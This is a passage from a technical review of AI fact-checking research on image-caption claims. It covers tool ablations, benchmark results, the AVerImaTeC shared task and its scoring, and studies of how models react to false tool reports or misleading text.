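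A system can score high on VERITE without checking facts. *Evidence Triangulation* reports results for MUSE, a small classifier that relies on similarity between the image, the caption and the search results. MUSE scored 80.5% at separating true image-caption pairs from out-of-context ones, slightly above DEFAME's 78.4%. When a search returns the original article or a near copy, the similarity between its caption and the one being checked is enough to identify a true pair. On real posts from X, MUSE did little better than chance.

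### When incomplete evidence did worse than none

Braun and colleagues also ran ablations, removing one tool at a time. The table shows accuracy in percent. The MOCHEG score appears in the preprint as micro-F1, which equals accuracy when each claim gets exactly one label.

| Version | VERITE | MOCHEG | ClaimReview2024+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct answer | 78.7 | 53.7 | 35.2 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 80.0 | 49.7 | 31.4 |
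| DEFAME, all tools | 83.9 | 59.2 | 69.7 |
| Without reverse image search | 73.7 | 58.2 | 64.0 |
| Without web search | 81.8 | 42.0 | 59.7 |
| Without image search | 81.4 | 57.8 | 63.7 |
| Without geolocation | 80.6 | 58.3 | 65.7 |
| One round only | 82.8 | 47.7 | 63.3 |

Without reverse image search, DEFAME scored five points lower on VERITE than GPT-4o with no tools. Without web search, it scored almost 12 points lower than GPT-4o on MOCHEG. Its 42.0% there is hardly better than the 39.5% it would score by calling every claim refuted.

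Reverse image search probably matters so much on VERITE because the dataset's out-of-context items pair a true caption with a picture of something else. If DEFAME can search only for the words, it finds pages confirming that the event took place and may accept the caption without learning that the picture doesn't match. MOCHEG's claims have no pictures, so without web search DEFAME must rely on the pages an image search returns, and for many claims it probably finds nothing useful. These explanations are guesses, because Braun and colleagues don't break down the verdicts of the reduced versions.

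The comparison with plain GPT-4o also mixes two effects, because a reduced DEFAME differs from it in prompts as well as evidence. DEFAME's prompts direct the model to judge from what it has found, while the baseline is free to answer from memory. A version with DEFAME's prompts and every tool switched off would separate the two effects, but Braun and colleagues don't report one. The reduced versions' VERITE and MOCHEG scores probably come from single runs, since they are identical in the preprint and the final paper although the other scores changed. Chance is still unlikely to explain the losses, because repeated runs of the baselines and the full system varied by less than a point on these two measures.

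On the new claims in ClaimReview2024+, every reduced version beat both baselines by at least 24 points. Incomplete evidence seems to help when the model has no information about a claim, but to hurt when it displaces information the model already had.

Accuracy also depends on the model using the tools. With the smaller GPT-4o mini, the full DEFAME scored 67.1% on VERITE, 0.9 percentage points more than the 66.2% that calling every caption false would score.

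### DEFAME's errors and what readers thought of its reports

For the preprint, Braun and colleagues studied 20 of DEFAME's wrong verdicts on VERITE. The most common cause was premature judgment, where DEFAME accepted a claim once it had found any picture matching the caption. In one case, the caption described members of the Air Force Officers' Spouses Club at a luncheon on April 24. DEFAME confirmed through a web search that such a photograph exists and accepted the claim without checking whether it was the photograph in the claim.

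Failed retrieval caused a quarter of the errors. One claim was that an image showed fish and a net hanging from power lines after a road accident with a fishing boat. DEFAME searched for three rounds and found nothing, partly because the original was a news video on YouTube, which it couldn't read. DEFAME wrote in its report that the claim "cannot be confirmed or refuted", but still labeled the image out of context, treating a lack of evidence as evidence against the claim. In three other cases, the label in VERITE was wrong and DEFAME was right.

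The final paper covers 119 errors on VERITE and ClaimReview2024+. The most frequent error was confusing similar labels such as "refuted" and "misleading", which is much less serious than accepting a false claim. Missing evidence, premature judgment, faulty reasoning and wrong labels also recurred.

People rated reports on 36 claims on a scale of 1 to 5. They found DEFAME's reports about as coherent as those of step-by-step GPT-4o but significantly more complete, meaning that the evidence better justified the verdict. Only 31 of the 185 ratings were for GPT-4o. Both systems correctly accepted the caption of a photograph of a policeman's boot on a protester's shoulder at the 2010 Toronto summit. GPT-4o's only justification was that the scene fitted the event, while DEFAME's report cited newspaper articles that carried the picture. GPT-4o's lower rating for completeness isn't surprising, because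 it had no search and therefore no sources to cite.

### Search with newer models

Some of the same researchers tested newer models in *VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026). They collect claims from 104 fact-checking organizations, adding new ones every quarter. They ran each model with and without web search on 1,000 claims from the first quarter of 2026, which was after every model's knowledge cutoff. As in DEFAME, the search excluded anything published after the claim.

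A model scores each claim from −1 for false or misleading to 1 for sound, with 0 for undecided. The error is the average squared distance from the correct score. Answering 0 every time gives an error of about 1, while completely reversing a verdict adds a squared error of 4 for that claim.

| Model | All claims, no search | All claims, search | Claims with images, no search | Claims with images, search |
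|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.453 | 0.183 | 0.451 | 0.134 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.632 | 0.275 | 0.553 | 0.250 |
| Qwen 3.5 (397B) | 0.887 | 0.318 | 0.828 | 0.263 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.701 | 0.353 | 0.644 | 0.271 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.675 | 0.360 | 0.590 | 0.328 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.636 | 0.388 | 0.508 | 0.335 |
| GPT-4o | 0.826 | 0.841 | 1.050 | 1.141 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.943 | 0.863 | 1.127 | 0.934 |

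Search reduced error by 39% to 64% for the six newer models at the top of the table, but did not reduce it for GPT-4o. Search did raise the share of claims that GPT-4o put in the correct third of the scale from 45% to 60%, so its remaining mistakes must have become more extreme.

Search helped mostly with sound claims. Without it, many models tended to reject whatever they didn't recognize. With search, Gemini 3.1 Pro's error fell from 1.210 to 0.643 on sound claims but rose from 0.049 to 0.132 on false or misleading ones, so it accepted more true claims and a few more false ones. However, the sound claims are somewhat artificial. Fact-checkers rarely publish verdicts on sound claims, so Rothermel and colleagues had language models write corrected versions of false ones.

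DEFAME's stages no longer helped Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or Gemma 4, which all did better with plain search. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had an error of 0.282 inside DEFAME and 0.183 with plain search. Much of the difference came from videos, which DEFAME was not designed for. On claims with images, Claude Opus 4.6's error was 0.157 inside DEFAME and 0.134 with plain search. Newer models may plan their own searches well enough that a fixed procedure makes their results worse.

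VeriTaS also supports the explanation that GPT-4o remembered VERITE's claims. When Rothermel and colleagues ran the models without search on claims going back to 2020, the average error rose from about 0.6 on claims from before a model's knowledge cutoff to more than 0.8 on later ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it rose from about 0.3 to more than 0.7.

### Real posts

Most of these collections use claims that fact-checkers or researchers have tidied up. In *RW-Post*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) instead traced claims checked by Snopes back to the original social media posts. They tested GPT-4o mini on 1,268 posts, each true, false or unproven. It got 30.6% right from the text alone and 34.5% from the text and image. With the text and evidence taken from the Snopes article, accuracy was 84.5%, and adding the image made almost no difference (83.8%).

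Finding the evidence was much harder than using it. Xu and colleagues also tested complete systems that had to search the web, all built on GPT-4o mini. Their own system, AgentFact, got 57.8% right, and DEFAME got 46.5%. Accuracy was about 27 points higher with supplied evidence than with AgentFact's own searches. That gap may overstate how much searching lowers accuracy, because GPT-4o extracted the supplied evidence from finished fact-checks and may have carried over some of the fact-checkers' reasoning. The systems that searched were also not allowed to use Snopes.

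Evidence changed which mistakes GPT-4o mini made. It recognized 7.5% of false posts from text alone and 84.0% with the supplied evidence. But it also left questions open less often with the evidence, and the share of unproven posts it labelled correctly fell from 49.3% to 31.0%.

In an ablation of an earlier version of AgentFact, removing text search lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 37.3%, while removing reverse image search and the related image checks lowered it only to 53.4%. Even without text search, the system did slightly better than GPT-4o mini given no evidence, which was not true of DEFAME on MOCHEG.

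*Evidence Triangulation* also found no harm from partial evidence. It used posts from X that other users had labelled through Community Notes, the platform's system for adding context to misleading posts. The researchers trained a small classifier, TRENT, separately for each combination of evidence. On all 557 test posts, its macro-F1 was 59.2 with no evidence, 59.5 with image search results only, 61.8 with text search results only, and 63.1 with both. On the 120 posts whose notes raters supported most strongly, image searches alone raised the score from 63.3 to 68.3, while text searches alone raised it only to 64.0. Unlike DEFAME, each version of TRENT was trained on the kind of evidence it would later receive, so it could learn how much to rely on that evidence.

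Correct verdicts can also rest on poor evidence. One post in RW-Post claimed that a photograph showed 26 corrupt politicians shortly before their execution in China. AgentFact correctly called this false, but its main evidence was a page of search results for stock photos of death-row inmates. The Snopes fact-checker had found the original caption, which identified a sentencing rally for convicted criminals in Wenzhou in 2004.

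### Images with no caption to check

*EviScene* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores the evidence as well as the verdict, and removes the caption. A model gets an image and a general instruction to verify it, so it has to work out what needs checking. One image shows the opening of a museum that, according to the records, was still under construction. The test set has 377 images that the facts support and 1,150 that they refute. Image generators made about four-fifths of them, including many of the supported ones, so detecting that an image is synthetic isn't enough to tell whether the facts support it.

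With tools, a model can search the web, run a reverse image search, read pages, compare pictures and look again at part of the image, taking up to 24 actions in total. Balanced accuracy is the average of the scores on supported and refuted images. The last two columns show how often the verdict was right and the explanation gave sufficient grounds for it. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Balanced accuracy, image only | With tools | Right with sufficient grounds, image only | With tools |
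|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9 | 78.1 | 3.7 | 50.5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 75.6 | 81.6 | 9.1 | 42.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.6 | 62.4 | 5.6 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 68.7 | 71.7 | 6.7 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.7 | 72.3 | 1.7 | 42.9 |

The tools improved the explanations far more than the verdicts. Some of this difference comes from the measure itself, because a model without search can rarely document an outside fact. Even with tools, GPT-5.5 gave the right verdict on about 75% of the images, and about a third of those verdicts lacked sufficient grounds. Gemini 3.7 Flash judged whether the grounds were sufficient. It was also one of the models under test, but it had reference material to compare the answers with.

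With tools, the small Qwen3.5-9B recognized 93% of the refuted images, up from 52%, but accepted only 51% of the supported ones, down from 79%. It seems to have rejected images when it couldn't find support for them, much as DEFAME did with the fish on the power lines. Training on reviewed investigations and then on corrections to its own decisions brought the two figures to 78% and 80%, for a balanced accuracy of 79.1%.

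The gains were also smaller on the 289 test images collected from the web, where Qwen3.5-9B scored 74.5% from the image alone, 73.3% with tools, and 77.2% with tools after training. Most of its improvement therefore came on images made for the benchmark.

Wang and colleagues also removed tools from the trained model. Without web search, balanced accuracy fell from 79.1% to 74.4%, and the share of correct verdicts with sufficient grounds fell from 52.3% to 35.9%. Removing both kinds of image search lowered balanced accuracy to 74.5%. All three accuracies are higher than the untrained model's 65.7% without tools, but the study includes no model trained to judge without tools, so it can't show whether incomplete evidence was worse than none.

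### When pictures help as evidence

A search returns pictures as well as text, and giving the pictures to the model does not always help. *Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?* tested this on MOCHEG's text claims. Four models received the text evidence that fact-checkers had used, alone, with a picture from the fact-check, or with a picture that a program had retrieved.

| Model | Text only | With the fact-checker's picture | With a retrieved picture |
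|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.2% | 63.5% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.7% | 62.0% | 59.6% |
| Qwen2-VL | 50.9% | 50.6% | 49.0% |
| Llama-3.2-V | 49.6% | 46.2% | 41.2% |

Pictures lowered accuracy for every model, and retrieved pictures lowered it more. GPT-4o lost little accuracy, because the pictures helped with some claims and hurt with others. Among the claims the researchers examined for this effect, a picture corrected GPT-4o's verdict on 51 and made it wrong on 61. Two annotators judged 80 of these 112 pictures unnecessary because they repeated the text or showed something irrelevant, such as a portrait of a politician. The pictures that made a verdict wrong were more often unnecessary than those that corrected one. A picture was necessary, for example, for a claim about a scene in *The Simpsons*, where the text evidence described a real mayor's trip to Mexico.

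GPT-4o would score 68.0% if someone could always choose the best combination of evidence for each claim. That figure is optimistic because choosing the best of three attempts requires knowing the correct answer, and doing so would raise the score even if the attempts differed only by chance.

The researchers then trained one model to write an assessment of whether the picture was needed, and a second to give the verdict using that assessment. This method raised accuracy with retrieved evidence from 47.7% to 54.6%. Simply removing the pictures that the first model called unnecessary gave only 49.2%. Most of the gain therefore came from the written assessment, which also covers the claim and the text evidence, rather than from removing unnecessary pictures.

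Retrieved pictures, by contrast, improved DEFAME's accuracy. When Braun and colleagues stopped passing them to its later stages, accuracy fell from 59.2% to 56.1% on MOCHEG and from 83.9% to 82.0% on VERITE. The remaining pictures may have helped because DEFAME drops results it considers irrelevant before they reach the report. On VERITE, the retrieved pictures also let DEFAME compare them with the picture in the claim, a step it skipped in the case of the officers' spouses.

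## A shared competition on real image-text claims

The web search studies described so far used different claims, search tools and scores, so their results are hard to compare. In the AVerImaTeC shared task, an open competition held for a fact-checking workshop in March 2026, six teams ran their systems on the same 352 test claims. All six could use the same store of web pages and had to submit evidence along with their verdicts.

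### The claims and the evidence store

*AVERIMATEC* (Cao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,297 claims from an initial set of 2,353 fact-checking articles. Each claim pairs a statement with one or more images. About a third of the claims concern India and a quarter concern the United States. The dataset excludes claims about edited pictures, so an authenticity detector would be of little use here.

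For each claim, one annotator turned the fact-checker's reasoning into about three questions and answered them using only pages published before the claim. A second annotator, who could not see the fact-checker's article, chose a verdict from those answers alone. If the two verdicts differed, other annotators revised the answers and repeated the check. Cao and colleagues dropped the roughly 7% of claims whose verdicts still differed. The date limit excludes the fact-check that settled the claim, but it is approximate because software estimated when each page was published.

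Each claim gets one of four verdicts: "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" or "conflicting or cherry-picked". A claim is refuted if the evidence contradicts either the statement or the way the image is used. "Not enough evidence" means the evidence can't settle the claim. "Conflicting or cherry-picked" applies when the evidence is contradictory or the claim is true but misleading. Based on the published percentages, the test set has 275 refuted claims, 49 supported, 21 with not enough evidence and 7 conflicting or cherry-picked.

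The organizers supplied an evidence store so that teams wouldn't have to pay for searches. According to *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*, it holds about 2,200 web addresses per test claim from text searches and another 28 from reverse image search, plus pictures. Some searches were meant to find plausible but irrelevant pages, for example by replacing one city with another or looking for different events involving the same people.

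In another respect the store is easier to search than the open web. The organizers used the annotators' own questions and answers as search queries and added the pages the annotators had cited. The right page is therefore normally in the store, although a system still has to find it among thousands.

The organizers also excluded fact-checking sites, apparently without complete success. *VILLAIN at AVerImaTeC* (Jung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the winning system, which was checking a claim that a photograph shows a 101-year-old woman with her newborn 17th child. The retrieved pages include articles from Snopes, The Quint and Africa Check explaining that she is holding her great-granddaughter. The claim is dated 2024, but the story had circulated since 2016, so these older fact-checks passed the date limit. For a recycled rumor like this one, the system only has to find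 an existing fact-check.

### A right verdict that earns nothing

Each system returns up to ten pieces of evidence per claim. A judge model, Gemma 3 27B, compares them with the annotators' answers, rewritten as statements. If a matching statement comes with a picture, the judge also rates how similar the two pictures are from 0 to 10, and a rating below 8 cancels the match. Then

Evidence score = annotators' statements matched / all annotators' statements

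A claim counts as correct only if the verdict is right and the evidence score reaches 0.3. The final score is the share of claims that pass both tests.

One claim in the dataset, from a Facebook post of August 2020, is that a photograph shows Kamala Harris with her parents and that she is not a black American. The annotators' evidence has five statements:

1. The photograph dates from 2016.
2. Harris's mother died in 2009.
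3. The couple beside Harris are two supporters at a gala.
4. Harris has Jamaican and Indian parents.
5. A person with such parents can be a black American.

Suppose a system identifies the couple as two supporters and answers "refuted". The verdict is right, and the couple's identity is enough to refute the claim about her parents. But the system matched only one of five statements, so its evidence score is 0.2 and it gets no credit. If it also reported her parents' origins, the evidence score would be 0.4 and the same verdict would count.

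At the threshold of 0.3, one match is enough for a claim with three statements (0.33) but not for a claim with four (0.25), so the difficulty depends partly on how finely an annotator divided up the reasoning. The choice of threshold also affects scores. In the dataset paper, one system built on Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 17% at a threshold of 0.3 and 10% at 0.4.

Tariq and Kementchedjhieva (2026) object in *REVEAL* that such scoring hides correct verdicts based on partial evidence. Their system chose the right verdict for 73% of the 152 development claims, which teams used for tuning, but scored only 30% under the evidence condition. The winning system chose the right verdict for 91% and scored 63%. But 93% of these claims are refuted, so without the evidence condition, a program that always answered "refuted" would have beaten both systems.

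### The 2026 results

All six teams beat the organizers' baseline, a simpler system that also searches the store. People rated a sample of each team's evidence from 0 to 5 for how fully it covered the annotators' evidence, and the last column shows the average rating.

| Team | Main model | Evidence score | Final score | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUMANE | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.5358 | 0.5455 | 4.0 |
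| ADA-AGGR | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.4629 | 0.5369 | 3.5 |
| AIC CTU | GPT-5.1 | 0.3251 | 0.3466 | 3.84 |
| XxP | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.2703 | 0.2557 | 2.36 |
| REVEAL | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.2771 | 0.2358 | 1.9 |
| fv | – | 0.1626 | 0.1591 | – |
| Baseline | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.1707 | 0.1136 | – |

HUMANE's score corresponds to 192 of the 352 claims and ADA-AGGR's to 189, so first and second place were nearly tied. The baseline's score corresponds to 40 claims.

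HUMANE calls its model eight times per claim. In the three calls that analyze evidence, the model examines pages found through the text, examines pages found through the image, and compares all the pages and pictures to find contradictions. In the example of the 101-year-old woman, the comparison separated the sites repeating the story from those that traced it to a satirical website. The model then writes 20 questions with answers in four more calls, and in the last call it picks the ten best and gives a verdict.

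ADA-AGGR runs every retrieval method on every claim and combines the results, so it never has to choose a tool. Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026) explain in *Take It All* that a system that picks the wrong tool can't recover later. In their tests, ADA-AGGR took about six minutes per claim.

### What separated the teams

The choice of model made a large difference. When Jung and colleagues ran HUMANE's system with several models on the development claims, it scored 27% with the smallest, Qwen3-VL-2B, 53% with the 32-billion-parameter version, and 63% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro raised ADA-AGGR's score from 31% to 45%. The rest of the system mattered at least as much, since Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about twice as high in HUMANE as in ADA-AGGR on the same claims. The teams used different judge models for these tests, but both got results close to their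 official ones.

The organizers also credit HUMANE's better page scraping. Their software had extracted text from only 64% of the web addresses found by text search. HUMANE opened the missing pages in an automated browser, which increased the average number of readable pages per test claim from 1,429 to 1,789. On the development set, the extra pages raised the final score by 1.6 to 3.3 points, depending on the model. This is equivalent to two to five claims, about as much as the scores varied between runs. Evidence scores improved more clearly, by 3.0 to 3.8 points. HUMANE's three analysis calls raised the final score slightly more than the extra pages did, by 3.5 to 4.9 points.

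Most teams searched in two stages. A fast search narrows thousands of pages to a few hundred candidates, and a slower model then ranks them by how well their meaning fits the query. In REVEAL, adding the second stage raised the development score from 25.7% to 30.3%. HUMANE also gives its model the segments before and after each one it selects, which should keep more captions with their dates.

Searching with words and pictures together was especially valuable in ADA-AGGR. Upravitelev and colleagues tested this on a version built on Qwen3-VL-8B, which scored 33.6% on the development claims. Without combined image-text search, it scored 11.8% and answered "not enough evidence" for 69 claims, when that was the right verdict for only six. Without text search, it scored 17.1%. Removing image-only search lowered the score by only about one point. Fine visual detail seems to have mattered less,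 because shrinking the pictures by a factor of eight lowered the score by half a point, though plain accuracy fell from 71% to 65%. It also cut the time per claim from 475 seconds to 76.

The organizers also recommend using several reverse image search engines, because one engine often finds pages that another misses. The results only weakly support this. AIC CTU, the team that added a second engine, Google Lens, finished well behind two teams that relied on the supplied results. Ullrich and Drchal didn't test their system without the image search, so the search's contribution is unknown.

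### AIC CTU's single call

The system from Ullrich and Drchal, with its two searches and single model call, is the easiest to follow from start to finish. The photograph captioned "three bicycles outside Lyon station, May 2026" might pass through it like this:

1. The text search returns seven segments of pages about Lyon, its stations and its bicycles. They become sources 1 to 7.
2. Google Lens finds the page "À vélo dans Paris" from September 2019, which becomes source 11. Numbers from 11 to 19 belong to the first image, those from 21 to 29 to a second image, and so on.
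3. A script adds examples of evidence from similar training claims, so that the model imitates the annotators' style.
4. GPT-5.1 receives all this with the caption and photograph. It writes up to ten questions and answers them from the sources, for example "When did the photograph first appear?" and "By September 12, 2019", citing source 11.
5. In the same response, it rates its agreement with each of the four verdicts from 1 to 5, chooses the likeliest, here "refuted", and explains why.
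6. A script joins each question to its answer and attaches the small picture from source 11 to the evidence that cites it.

Unlike DEFAME, the system can't search again if its first searches miss the Paris page. But each image search adds only about $0.003 to the cost of the model call. Paid scraping could add up to $0.05 per image, but Ullrich and Drchal suggest free software instead.

The system scored 31% on the development set with only the answers as evidence, and 39% with the questions attached. An answer such as "By September 12, 2019" leaves out what happened by then, so a judge can't easily match it to anything. The eight-point gain came from presenting the evidence in a form the judge could use, with no improvement in the search.

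### Insufficient and conflicting evidence

All the systems did badly when the right verdict was "not enough evidence". HUMANE judged none of these 21 test claims correctly, ADA-AGGR one and AIC CTU three. The baseline did best with four, perhaps because it found so little evidence. Of the seven claims labelled as conflicting, HUMANE got two right and the other systems got none.

Some of these failures may come from the scoring. A statement that no answer exists is harder to match than a statement of fact, and the judge's instructions in the dataset paper treat "no answer could be found" as contradicting any definite answer. A system that reports an inconclusive date could therefore lose the match. But the verdicts were often wrong too. When Upravitelev and colleagues measured accuracy without the evidence score, their system with Gemini 3 Pro recognized 94% of the refuted claims in the development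 set but only one of the six with not enough evidence.

HUMANE's prompts may have made this worse. The analysis calls list what information is missing, but the next prompt instructs the model to write questions and answers that act as "smoking guns" and support a decision. The final call receives only these questions and answers, so it may get no record of what is missing.

Tariq and Kementchedjhieva describe errors where REVEAL failed to reject a false claim and where it rejected a true one. One claim was that some pictures showed the renovation of a hospital in Cuttack, India, just before a visit by the prime minister. REVEAL found reports of the visit but nothing about the pictures, and answered "not enough evidence". That answer was reasonable given what it had found, but the annotators had refuted the claim. Another claim was that Finland's Kummakivi rock has stood on top of another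 rock for 11,000 years. REVEAL found a page that said 11,500 years and rejected the claim, which the annotators considered supported. REVEAL adds words like "hoax" and "false" to the claim when it searches and gives those results the most weight, which may have biased it toward rejection.

Google's reverse image search found no page from before the claim date for about 13% of the images in the original experiments, so there was no image evidence to judge. Asking good questions doesn't help in such cases. One Gemini system devised better questions than a Gemma system but retrieved worse evidence, because more of its questions depended on reverse image search, and the results didn't answer 63% of those.

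### Verdicts with human-gathered evidence

Cao and colleagues also gave models the annotators' evidence, so the models did not have to search for it. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on the test claims. In two of the systems, Qwen2.5 processed the text and another model processed the images.

| Models | Refuted | Supported | Not enough evidence | Conflicting | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
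| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84 | 92 | 52 | 0 | 82 |
| Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-VL | 87 | 47 | 62 | 0 | 78 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63 | 84 | 62 | 0 | 64 |
| Qwen2.5 and LLaVA | 55 | 47 | 90 | 0 | 55 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash scored at most 17% when it had to find its own evidence, compared with 82% when it was given the annotators' evidence. This gap overstates the effect of poor searching, because the annotators' evidence passes the threshold automatically and a system's own evidence often doesn't. The threshold also affects the test without search, where Qwen scored 2%. Qwen had almost no evidence to submit, so it would have scored close to zero however good its verdicts were, and its score is not a no-tool baseline in the usual sense.

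The 82% is only four points above the 78% that always answering "refuted" would give. Gemini recognized 92% of the supported claims while still rejecting most of the false ones, which is a more useful result.

Given the annotators' evidence, the models recognized between 11 and 19 of the 21 claims that lacked enough evidence, far more than any competing system did. That evidence sometimes states outright that no answer could be found, which is a strong hint. A system doing its own search has to decide whether the answer doesn't exist or it looked in the wrong place. None of the models recognized any of the seven conflicting claims, even with the annotators' evidence, so better searching alone probably won't solve that problem. But the models were all older, and seven claims are too few for a reliable estimate.

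### How far to trust the scores

The high share of refuted claims affects the final scores even with the evidence condition. About 158 of HUMANE's 192 successes were on refuted claims. If it had submitted the same evidence and answered "refuted" every time, it would still have scored about 45%, ten points more than AIC CTU. REVEAL succeeded on none of the 49 supported claims, so a newsroom that checks many true captions would find a system like this far less useful than its rank suggests.

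It is also unclear how much the models relied on memory of their training data. Only 22 test claims appeared after January 2025, when the training data of HUMANE's model ends. HUMANE got 73% of these right and 53% of the older ones, and most other teams also did better on the newer claims. The organizers suggest that this is because evidence about recent events is easier to find. These results don't suggest that the systems depended on memory, but HUMANE's advantage amounts to only about four claims, and the other teams' models have different training cutoffs.

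The automatic evidence score is a rough measure. Participants rated the coverage of samples of the submitted evidence, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.31 with the automatic scores, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The correlation between pairs of human raters was 0.50. For HUMANE's evidence alone, the correlation between the ratings and the automatic scores was only 0.06. HUMANE submitted only text, while some of the annotators' evidence includes the claim's own image, which the raters often considered unnecessary.

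The human ratings match the final ranking on the winner and the weaker teams. However, raters scored AIC CTU's evidence above ADA-AGGR's (3.84 versus 3.5), although ADA-AGGR's final score was 19 points higher. With 25 claims rated per team, the difference in ratings could be chance. Or AIC CTU may have found better evidence than its final score suggests and lost points for how it presented that evidence.

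## Experiments that give the model wrong or irrelevant evidence

Comparing a model's answers with and without a tool measures the tool's net effect, which combines the answers it corrects with the ones it makes wrong. To isolate the harm from a wrong tool result, researchers can write one themselves and give it to the model with the image.

### A false report from a detector

In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) used photographs from Visual Genome, a collection in which people have labeled the objects. For objects labeled as present, they wrote two short detector reports without running a detector, one in which the detector had found the object with high confidence and one in which it had found no such object. They then asked Qwen3-VL-30B, an open model, whether the object was visible, and recorded the probability it gave to "yes".

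| Instructions to the model | Report: object found | Report: nothing found |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.993 | 0.142 |
| Distrust tools that contradict the image | 0.991 | 0.461 |

The model had the photograph in every case, but one false sentence lowered its average probability from near certainty to about one in seven. Instructing the model to distrust contradictory tools more than tripled that probability, but it remained below one half.

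We can't tell from these averages whether the model became doubtful about every object or flatly denied most of them and held firm on the rest. Liu and colleagues also give no figure for the photograph without a report, so the 0.993 includes any help from the true report. They tested only false denials, but detectors also report things that aren't there, as Grounding DINO did in Pelican. A model might resist that kind of error better or worse.

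### How far belief should fall

Some loss of confidence is reasonable, because a detector that finds nothing is evidence that there is nothing to find. Bayes' rule gives the right amount. Let p be the probability that the object is present, judging from the photograph, m the share of present objects that the detector misses, and n the share of absent objects for which it correctly reports "none". After a report of "none", the probability that the object is present is

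p × m / (p × m + (1 − p) × n)

Suppose the photograph alone makes a reader 99% sure. Suppose also that the detector misses 22% of present objects, as Woodpecker's corrected answers did in the random setting, and reports "none" for 95% of absent ones. Then the result is

0.99 × 0.22 / (0.99 × 0.22 + 0.01 × 0.95) = 0.2178 / 0.2273 ≈ 0.96

The model's belief should barely move, because a detector this fallible often reports "none" for objects that are present. The detector would have to miss only about one in 630 present objects to justify a fall from 0.99 to 0.142. Even the fall to 0.461, which the model reached with the skeptical instruction, would require a miss rate of only about one in 120.

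The illustration gives the photograph too much weight, though, because its 22% miss rate is an average over easy and hard objects. A detector will overlook a large bicycle in the foreground much less often. Belief that the bicycle is there should fall to 0.68 if the detector misses only 2% of such objects, or if the miss rate stays at 22% but the reader was only 90% sure to begin with. If the miss rate were 2% and the reader were only 90% sure, the answer would be 0.16, close to what the model gave. But this combination would be rare, since detectors usually miss objects more often when they are hard to make out in the photograph.

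A model needs the detector's error rates to do this calculation, but the evidence it receives rarely includes them. Developers could measure m and n on their own images and put both numbers in the prompt. That would be more informative than a general warning, though it isn't clear that a model would use them correctly.

### When a real tool is wrong

Liu and colleagues also studied mistakes that tools made on their own. The same model answered multiple-choice questions from five test sets using six tools, including a text reader, an object detector and a cropping tool. The researchers asked the model for its best answer so far before and after each tool call. They then sampled 1,000 calls and had another multimodal model judge whether each output could be checked against the image and, if so, whether it was correct. The second model judged 802 of the outputs to be checkable.

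In 309 of these cases, the output was wrong and the model's earlier answer was right. The model switched to a wrong answer in 43 of the 309 (13.9%).

That is far less damage than the invented reports did, for two likely reasons. The invented reports directly contradicted the right answer, whereas a real output can be wrong about something that doesn't affect the question, such as the exact edge of a box. The real detector also returned the picture with its boxes drawn on it, which the model could have used to identify a misplaced box, while the invented reports were only text.

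The 13.9% is a rough estimate. When the judging model labeled the same calls twice, its labels for whether the output was checkable or correct disagreed on 35% of them. The answers before and after each call don't depend on those labels, but the choice of the 309 cases does. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 10% to 18%. Some of the 43 answers might have changed even if the output had been correct, since any addition to the prompt can change a close decision.

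Liu and colleagues conclude that keeping a bad output from the model is safer than relying on the model to discount it, and they built a small program that blocks unpromising tool calls.

Tools can also lower accuracy when models use them badly. In *MEDVISTAGYM* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), giving models access to tools for answering questions about medical images lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 67.2% to 64.1%, and that of InternVL3-8B, a small open model, from 54.7% to 38.9%. The researchers read through failed answers and found calls to the wrong tool, calls at the wrong moment, badly formed requests, and faulty reasoning from the results. With no further training, GPT-5 reached 71.6% when it used the tools inside the researchers' more structured environment. Much of its loss therefore came from how it had used the tools.

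### Why a sentence can outweigh a picture

Researchers studied conflicts between text and image before anyone tested false detector reports. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, had GPT-4o write a true and a false description for each of several thousand questions about images. They gave these to ten models of the time, with a warning that the text might contain errors. This table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the models on questions about everyday photographs and about scanned documents.

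| Model | Photographs, no text | Photographs, false text | Documents, no text | Documents, false text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9 | 68.2 | 87.0 | 84.6 |
| GPT-4o | 78.4 | 70.8 | 85.0 | 73.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.8 | 51.6 | 69.4 | 38.2 |
| Claude Haiku | 50.1 | 25.5 | 68.8 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5 | 50.8 | 90.5 | 57.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5 | 28.7 | 53.6 | 10.0 |

Deng and colleagues called the pattern "blind faith in text", but the phrase fits only some of the models. Qwen2-VL-7B was the best of the six at reading both photographs and documents without accompanying text. With false text, it lost 41% of its accuracy on photographs and 36% on documents, while Claude Sonnet lost almost none, so resisting false text is a separate ability from reading images well.

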